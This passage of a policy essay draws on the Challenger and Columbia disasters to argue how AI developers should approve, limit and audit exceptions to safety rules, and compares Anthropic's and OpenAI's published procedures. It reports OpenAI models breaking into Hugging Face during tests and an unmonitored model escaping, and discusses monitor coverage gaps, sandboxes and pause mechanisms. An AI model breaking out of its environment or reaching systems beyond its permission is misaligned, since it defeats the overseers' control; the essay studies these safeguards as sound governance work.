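The constraint was on the nozzle joint, but a field joint failed, so the waivers did not directly cause the accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on both. Enforcing the constraint in July 1985 would have grounded Challenger for a time, but engineers could have fixed the nozzle joint and left the field joint unchanged. The case is much stronger evidence about record-keeping and habit than about what refusing one waiver would have achieved.

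### How damage came to seem normal

The standard for acceptable damage loosened as the damage grew. The designers had expected no erosion, but engineers found 0.053 inches of it after the second shuttle flight. By 1984, Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and had shown in the laboratory that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which Mulloy told the Commission was about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint.

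The physicist Richard Feynman, also a member of the Commission, rejected this sort of margin. He argued that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam does not have a safety factor of three, because the designers never meant the beam to crack. He also compared NASA's repeated launches to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to accept the risk again.

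A safe return was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 38% of the time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people inside an organisation come to see as normal what an outsider would call a departure from the rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains that she first chose Challenger as an example of misconduct, but later found that the three most controversial rule violations she had picked to study were not violations, because managers had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake and that the people involved had thought they were conforming. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the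 engineers' repeated repairs seemed to work, since the shuttle kept coming back.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book on the accident, Allinson (1998) objects that the word "mistake" hides the people who made choices. He points out that top officials, according to her own evidence, purposely weakened the internal safety system, and that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. He allows that the managers may have broken no rule by keeping the previous night's argument from their superiors, but thinks they should have spoken up anyway.

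The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Allinson suggests, since senior people can choose to cut safety staff and so create a workplace where engineers drift from the original standard without noticing. The accounts call for different precautions, but a company can easily take both. If Vaughan is right, an auditor who asks only whether everyone followed the procedure may find nothing wrong, so someone also has to compare today's practice with the original standard. Allinson's argument is a reason to put a named person's signature on every renewal.

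Threatening punishment is a poor substitute for requiring renewal or review. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that deterrence stops working once a departure from the rules seems normal, presumably because people don't expect to be punished for something they think is allowed.

NASA knew about the problem but still repeated it. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged the wing during launch. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. During the last flight, managers classed the strike as a "turnaround" issue, to be repaired after landing. As with JPMorgan's new model, the change of category hid a safety problem.

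### What a renewal should require

GitLab's published procedure sets a sound minimum standard for renewal. The company reviews each exception as its end date approaches, and anyone who wants more time must submit a new request and get it approved. This prevents automatic renewal, but people can still submit the old text with new dates.

Before renewing a grant, a safety committee should ask for evidence produced since day 0. The head of evaluations might have to submit it by day 70 so that the committee can decide by day 85. If the committee gives no answer, the grant ends on day 90. The renewal request should cover what the tests found, what the company did with the results, which models and tools have changed, and why the team still cannot get the same information with the classifiers on. It also helps if the committee asks whether it would issue the grant today had there been no earlier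 one.

A record of no accidents should count for as little as NASA's run of safe shuttle returns. Near misses are more informative, provided that someone wrote down beforehand what they expected. Suppose the committee expected no model to try to open an outside connection, and the monitor stopped two attempts. These attempts are like the first eroded O-ring, because the committee had assumed they would not happen. The team may call them proof that the monitor works, which is true in a sense, but the committee should still compare them with the zero it expected on day 0. If it renews the grant and treats two attempts as normal, four may seem like a small change at the next review.

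The compensating controls also need to be tested again. NASA checked the O-rings before each flight by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. After NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or other anomalies there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds per square inch, it was 88%. NASA used the higher pressure because the putty could hide a bad seal in a gentler test, but the test was probably adding to the damage it was meant to prevent. An AI developer could similarly find that its monitoring software needs a network connection that weakens the sandbox.

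A limit on consecutive renewals would force a broader decision. Suppose the committee may renew a grant twice, for a total of 270 days. After that, the team has to stop, the company has to change the rule, or the board has to approve one more term. The company should count renewals by the safeguard that is off and the stated need, not by the grant's title. Otherwise a team could restart the count by applying for "advanced cyber testing" after three terms of "cyber evaluation". A new grant that starts within 90 days after the old one ends could also count as a renewal, so that a week's pause does not reset the count.

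The limit of two is a judgement, and no research seems to support a better number. A hard stop could do harm, since a developer that keeps releasing models will keep needing to test them. When the limit is reached, the question should therefore go to the board rather than the testing ending automatically.

### The register and the people who read it

These checks work only if the company can find its exceptions. The register should link each exception to its grant, and each grant to the one it replaced. Without the second link, a permission that has lasted a year looks like four unrelated 90-day grants. Each entry should also record the suspended rule, the approver, the planned and actual end dates, the results from the compensating controls and the method used for any count.

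According to the Challenger records, closing a problem in Marshall's tracking system also took the launch constraint off the agenda. A register of exceptions should therefore have one field for whether the permission is still in force and another for whether the underlying problem has been solved. The software can mark the permission as expired on its end date. Marking the problem as solved should require evidence and the agreement of someone other than the person who requested the exception, and the item should stay on the agenda for the next review.

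Someone who holds neither key should then read a sample of the closed cases. An internal auditor who does not report to the head of evaluations could do it. The auditor would compare each request with the log and ask whether the stated reason was true, whether the engineer checked the sandbox and whether anyone used the result.

The sample has to include cases in which nothing went wrong. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only those past flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. According to the Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger took off. An auditor who reads only an evaluation team's incident reports could miss a pattern in the same way.

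When there are few exceptions, the auditor may as well read them all. If two of eight exceptions have a serious fault, a random sample of three will miss both about 36% of the time. Sampling makes more sense for a company with 400 closed exceptions. If 20 of those are faulty, a random sample of 40 has about a 12% chance of missing every one.

The results should go to a body above both keyholders, such as a committee of the board. Summaries can omit important warnings. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the space shuttle's O-rings that warned about low temperatures had been cut to one page, without the warning, by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. The board should therefore get certain facts directly from the register, including the age of every permission and the number of renewals, and neither keyholder should be able to trim them.

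Even full information may not be enough. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the erosion. The Commission thought the briefing should have led to corrective action before the next flight, but it concluded that flying was safe, and NASA kept flying. A board that receives a report "for information" can likewise let a permission continue. Any permission past its second renewal should end unless the board votes to continue it.

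### What the figures can show

Suppose the evaluation team has made 12 requests by day 90. The head approved eight, refused three and sent one to the committee because it was outside the grant. The grant uses strict cascade, so every exception should have ended with it.

| Measure | Result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exceptions used | 8 of 10 (80%) | How close the team came to the limit | How long the classifiers were off |
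| Share of exception-days used | 56 of 140 (40%) | How much of the permitted time the team needed | Whether the tests overlapped |
| Days with any classifiers off | 45 of 90 (50%) | How ordinary the departure has become | How dangerous the tests were |
| Refusal rate | 3 of 11 decisions (27%) | That the head sometimes refuses | Whether the head refused the right requests |
| Consecutive renewals | 0 so far | How long the need has lasted | Whether the need is genuine |
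| Exceptions alive after expiry | 1 on day 91, when there should be none | That the shutdown or the register failed | Whether a model did anything in that time |

The first three rows describe the same tests, but a team that wanted a larger grant would quote the 80% and a critic would quote the 50%, so the committee should see all three. The committee also should not base the next cap only on the last quarter's use, which would give the team a reason to use up its exceptions in the final weeks. A burst of requests after day 75 would suggest this, though a new model arriving late could also cause it.

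A refusal rate of zero is easy to misread. The head may be approving every request without reading it. But the team may also have learned what the head will accept and stopped asking for anything else, or the software may reject bad requests before the head sees them. Some refusals also happen in conversation. If the head approved all eight formal requests but the team dropped four drafts after the head questioned them, the recorded rate would be zero and the real rate closer to a third (4 of 12). Recording withdrawn drafts would help separate these explanations, as would the planted requests that test whether the head is paying attention.

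A target would make the refusal rate less informative, because a head who had to refuse 10% of requests could ask a friendly colleague to submit a few hopeless ones.

Only the last row is reason enough to act on its own. If even one exception is still active on day 91, a safeguard may be off without anyone's permission, so somebody should re-enable the classifiers that day and find out why they were off.

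### When to change the rule

A company that often grants exceptions to a rule has to decide whether to remove the rule or fix the cause of the exceptions, and the frequency alone doesn't show which is right. Over six months, NASA waived its launch constraint for every flight the constraint applied to. Deleting the constraint would have made the records match the practice, but it would have been wrong because the joint was dangerous.

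Changing the rule makes sense if the cases are alike, the rule's purpose does not apply to them, and someone can write down the conditions that make them safe. Suppose the team has run 24 evaluations in the sealed environment over three terms. The auditor has read all of them, the isolation held each time under deliberate attack, and the head's decisions depended on the same few facts. The company could then amend the rule to allow that type of test on models no more capable than those already tested, and to require the same isolation and monitoring.

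If the head had instead refused a quarter of the requests for reasons that varied from case to case, the second key would still be useful, and the company should keep the exceptions, however many there are. The same is true if most requests came from one team with an unrealistic deadline. Moving the deadline would eliminate those exceptions without weakening the rule for anyone.

The proposed amendment should come with the renewal history, and someone outside the evaluation team should argue against it. The new rule also needs a review date, because the 24 tests provide little evidence about a model that can do things M-3 could not.

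## How AI developers approve exceptions today

AI developers have published parts of an exception process, usually in documents about other subjects. This section compares these parts by who approves a class of exceptions, who approves each use, what the permission covers, when it ends, and what then happens to permissions still in use. Public documents don't fully cover all five points for any of the arrangements below.

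### Anthropic's exemptions from classifiers

Anthropic already grants customers exceptions in a way that is close to the worked example. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic adopted for its model Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful output. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Some legitimate science overlaps with that material, so Anthropic also built a vetting system for organisations it already has a relationship with. Anthropic checks that they are legitimate, have basic security in place and have followed its usage policy. Those that pass can receive exemptions from certain classifier actions, but Anthropic continues to monitor them.

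Anthropic reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it identifies potential misuse or a breach of the exemption's scope. Potential misuse is a suitably low threshold, since a mistaken suspicion only blocks some of the customer's answers. But Anthropic doesn't name an approver or an end date. So an exemption lasts until Anthropic notices a problem, and a customer that passed the checks for one model might keep the exemption for a much more capable one. AISI's permission for open internet access became outdated in much the same way.

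Anthropic also doesn't describe a second approval for each use. A customer with an exemption chooses what to ask. Approving each project would be feasible, even though approving thousands of prompts a day would be impractical. For example, a laboratory could name a vaccine study and have the relevant classifiers turned off for six weeks.

The standard behind the programme was stricter than this description suggests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, required the company to show that alternative controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" before it shared a model with reduced safeguards. It suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and a plan for incidents. Vetting alone would probably not meet that test, because it makes a malicious customer less likely but does not stop a thief from using an honest customer's stolen password.

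Anthropic's earlier plan relied more on vetting. In October 2024, the company intended to judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be, and called this vetting a compensating control, according to its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The checks it listed in May 2025 did not include the benefit of the use, though Anthropic may still have considered it. The difference matters because a trustworthy customer with no real need for an exemption should not get one, just as the head of evaluations should refuse a safe test that would change nothing.

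Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The current policy still allows exemptions for trusted users, but Anthropic does not appear to have published who now signs an exemption or how long it lasts.

### Temporary access to model weights

Anthropic's rules for its own staff are closer to two-key approval. An employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic described a similar arrangement as a non-binding plan in October 2024, and it was in place by May 2025.

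This approval comes at the moment of use and expires automatically. Suppose ten engineers each need one hour of access a week. Standing access would leave their accounts open to a thief for a total of 1,680 hours a week, compared with ten hours under one-hour permissions. Anthropic gives the same reason in general terms, saying that temporary access leaves its security staff less to watch and makes a thief who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights.

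Anthropic has not described the advance approval in any detail, though someone must decide which employees may make requests and for what kinds of work. It also does not say whether the second party is a manager, a security officer or a colleague, but it calls the check "peer review", which suggests a colleague. A colleague can catch an odd request but may be working to the same deadline as the person making it.

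A short permission also fails to protect the weights if the engineer can copy them before it expires. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights were one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes per second, copying them would take about 28 hours, far longer than a one-hour permission. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed.

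Version 2.2 of the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard had to withstand. It defined them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the exclusion covers the people who can ask for a key. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Two-party approval may well still stop one dishonest engineer, but Anthropic did not commit to a standard that required this.

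The same document lists among Anthropic's next steps "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better metrics on whether staff resolve exceptions on time. So in May 2025 the company had other exceptions to its security controls, knew of at least some and expected them to end. It did not disclose how many there were, who had approved them or how long they had lasted.

### When Anthropic missed its own deadline

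The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because staff wanted to improve their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It disclosed this and some other lapses in October 2024, and judged that none had posed more than a minimal risk. The disclosure does not mention any advance approval of the delay.

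Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval from three months to six, which cut the required rounds from four a year to two. A three-day exception would have solved the immediate problem. There was a reasonable argument for the longer interval, since a rushed evaluation can miss what a model can do. But a company with no way to approve small exceptions can only break or loosen a rule that is hard to meet, and Anthropic broke this one and then loosened it. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

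Version 3.0 went much further in that direction. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress towards them. A company that misses such a goal needs no exception, so nobody has to approve the shortfall beforehand or set a date for ending it.

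Disclosure partly replaces approval. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must address gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external review of these reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is real scrutiny, but it comes after a gap has opened. A reader may learn from a June report that a safeguard was weaker than recommended in March, but not whether anyone decided to allow it.

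Anthropic argues that fixed thresholds proved ambiguous and that some of the old policy's later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. If so, keeping the old rules would have required repeated exceptions that were not really temporary, and changing the rules was better than claiming to follow them. That argument is weaker for rules a company can follow on its own, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights. Neither the announcement nor the policy's change log describes a procedure for departing from the policy itself.

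### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence about dangerous models and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

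Of these, only the leadership's approval is a key. The leadership may decide without the advisory group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. A decision can take effect without the board's approval. If the advisory group objected to a launch on Monday and the chief executive approved it on Tuesday, the model could be in use by Wednesday. A board that met on Friday could withdraw it, but customers would already have had it for two days.

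OpenAI's leadership can add or remove safeguards without the group's agreement. This prevents a committee with a veto from blocking a decision by failing to meet, and it lets OpenAI add safeguards quickly. The framework could still allow quick additions if it let the leadership add safeguards alone but required the group's agreement to remove any.

The framework also contains a provision that resembles a grant. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

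OpenAI wrote these conditions before any particular case arose, which is good practice. However, it set no end date, so the clause lowers the requirement for the whole area, which makes it a rule change rather than an exception. One condition does limit how long the lower standard can last. If the other developer strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger still. But if the other developer withdrew its model, the clause would not require OpenAI to restore its old standard.

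OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which explains how the company will contain a model's risks, can act as a less obvious form of class approval. The framework applies to a new deployment only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing report addresses, so one accepted report can cover many later deployments, much as a standard change in IT covers many installations. This coverage ends if a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, means the report no longer reasonably applies. The advisory group decides unclear cases, which is the right default, but someone first has to notice that a case is unclear.

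OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 includes the EU Code's requirement to record why a model's risks are acceptable and what could undermine that justification. For models under the EU's AI Act, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined, it carries out a new assessment and updates its report on the model. This is milder than an early-end clause in a grant, which would stop the testing first.

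### What happened with Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. Outside experts suggested in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed the point at which it had promised to stop.

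On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running under the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

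OpenAI may have complied even though it slowed down rather than halted. The clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable standards, and the requirements it adopted in August may have done that. Outsiders can't easily tell, because it depends on what OpenAI had written down and when. A recorded exception that permitted named evaluations of Astra, in a named environment, until a certain date, would have been easier to check. Critics could then have argued about whether the exception was wise without also having to work out whether the evaluations were allowed.

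OpenAI was more open about how it stopped and restarted its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face incident the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. Staff then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. A significant number were still paused on 18 August.

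OpenAI in effect applied a strict cascade. It stopped everything that shared the suspected fault, and each workload needed a new clearance to restart, even if it had permission to run before. OpenAI has not disclosed who cleared each workload or whether the clearances expire. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the "safety" label as proof that the work is safe, since the tests that led to the incident were also safety work.

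The incident also exposed a problem that an exception register would not have caught. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every run that used tools. Nobody needed an exception to run this model unmonitored, because the rule had never covered it. A company that counts its exceptions should therefore also list the activities each safeguard does not cover.

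OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Teams that could save that computing power will be tempted to ask for exceptions and have a strong motive to argue that their own runs are harmless, so someone who doesn't share their computing budget should decide.

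### Vetoes and automatic pauses

In September OpenAI published guidelines that give individual reviewers more power than the Preparedness Framework gives the advisory group. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally each document would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but for now OpenAI only aspires to that.

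The senior reviewers include the heads or vice-presidents of the research departments, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Any one of them can veto a run. Before they see the safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes up the findings in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

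This is the older kind of dual control, in which several people judge the same act. It lacks the committee's advance decision about a class of exceptions and the lower officer's decision about a single use. The dissent report is still worth copying. A false claim in a confident document can mislead all three reviewers who read it, as the same screen misled all of Citibank's approvers. A second document from someone whose job is to find the error gives them a better chance of noticing it.

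It is unclear how firm the veto is. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive makes the final decisions. If the head of safety vetoed a run that the chief executive wanted, the framework and the guidelines would seem to conflict. OpenAI could resolve this by stating whether the chief executive may overrule a veto and, if so, who must be told.

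The guidelines are clearer about runs in progress. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. For example, if five runs rely on one sandbox and a sixth uses another, a flaw in the first sandbox should pause only those five. To pause the right runs quickly, OpenAI needs a current list of which runs depend on which safeguards.

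Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, according to 卜. In August, OpenAI had described a rule that relied on people to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly treats doubt as a reason to pause.

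Stopping the model now takes much less time than deciding to stop it. In November, OpenAI set out further safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research jobs can stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. If the alert and the teams' decision each took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass before the order, and the stop would then take up to 35 seconds. Any further improvement would have to come from faster decisions or more automatic stops. Work the model has already scheduled elsewhere may still run after its output stops.

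OpenAI has not yet put all these rules in one document. In August it promised to evolve the Preparedness Framework, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. An employee who wanted to know who could waive monitoring for a single run would have to piece together an answer from the April 2025 framework and the posts of August, September and November, and might not find one.

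### Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google DeepMind, high-level bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy, which sends the plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a Google compliance council. That wording could mean that one council's approval is enough or that all three must approve.

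A council that approves a response plan is similar to the granting authority in that it sets the terms on which other people will act. But a dangerous result triggers the plan, whereas a grant begins when someone wants to depart from a rule. The quoted passage also leaves open whether anyone has to approve individual steps under the plan.

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with helping to shape the criteria for choosing which risks to track. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published a two-stage procedure for exceptions. That fits the pattern in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The policies it describes set conditions for halting development, and developers may update the policies as they learn more. Halting development or updating a policy is a bigger step than a team needs when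 it has to suspend one safeguard for a fortnight.

### Approval from outside the company

The US government reportedly approved access to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, customer by customer. A chief executive who is keen to close a deal cannot appoint or dismiss an outside approver, which solves a problem that the internal arrangements leave open.

Approving a customer is still closer to issuing a grant than to approving a use. The customer may then send the model thousands of requests for several projects, and there is no second stage unless someone examines those projects. The method is also slow. An official who spent 20 minutes on each customer, for six hours a day, would need about 11 working weeks to get through 1,000 customers. The official could instead approve a class of similar customers, but would then depend on OpenAI to decide who belonged to it.

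A former Google DeepMind researcher has proposed a framework for government contracts that addresses some of the gaps in companies' own policies. It would count leadership overrides. OpenAI already documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it would only have to add how often the leadership overruled the group. One override in a year might reflect an honest disagreement, but twelve would suggest that the advisory group had become a formality.

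The proposal would also require two parties to approve retiring a standard, so that a developer can't avoid the exception process by deleting the rule. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the leadership decides. The leadership could therefore retire a standard without anyone else's agreement, though the board could reverse the decision. Material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval.

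Finally, the proposal rejects class-wide authorisation for profiling. This is compatible with the UK law that lets a Judicial Commissioner approve a whole category of datasets, because that law covers data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and this reason can hold for every dataset in the category. Whether a government should profile a particular person depends on facts about that person. Nobody can assess those facts for a class in advance, because people, unlike tests in a sealed sandbox, often differ in the respects that matter.

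### What is documented, absent or undisclosed

The table compares the main arrangements on the five questions. "Not stated" means that the developer's description includes no answer, though the developer may have one internally.

| Arrangement | Who approves the class | Who approves each use | Scope | When it ends | What happens to live permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier exemptions, 2025 | Not stated | No separate approval described | Certain classifier actions, for vetted organisations | No date stated | Anthropic may restore the classifiers |
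| Anthropic's access to weights | Not stated | A second party, at the time of the request | Access to weights, for a stated reason | Automatically, after a limited period | Not stated |
| OpenAI's lower safeguards after a rival's release | The leadership | No separate approval described | One area of capability | No date stated | Safeguards must stay above the rival's |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | No class approval described | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | One training run | When a new problem could invalidate the safety case | All affected runs pause |
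| OpenAI's restart after the Hugging Face incident | Not stated | OpenAI cleared each workload, approver not stated | One workload | No date stated | Workloads stayed paused until cleared |

AI developers have, between them, documented almost every part of the two-key design. Anthropic has approval at the moment of use and automatic expiry, while OpenAI records the conditions that would undermine a decision and pauses everything that depends on a failed safeguard. No developer has documented the step that connects these parts, in which a higher body approves a limited class of exceptions and a named lower officer then decides on each one.

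The published rules exclude some parts of two-key approval. The clearest case is at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group cannot block the leadership's decisions. An unpublished manual might add other checks, but giving the group a veto would contradict the framework.

Most of the other gaps may exist only because the companies haven't published what they do. Anthropic has some way of handling exceptions to its security controls, since it measures whether staff resolve them on time, and someone at OpenAI must have cleared the paused workloads. Either company could have a careful two-stage procedure that it has never described, or could simply have a manager approve or refuse requests by email.

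Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private, because an attacker who learned who approves exemptions would know whom to deceive. But a company could publish the maximum length of an exemption and the number now in force, since these would be of little use to an attacker.
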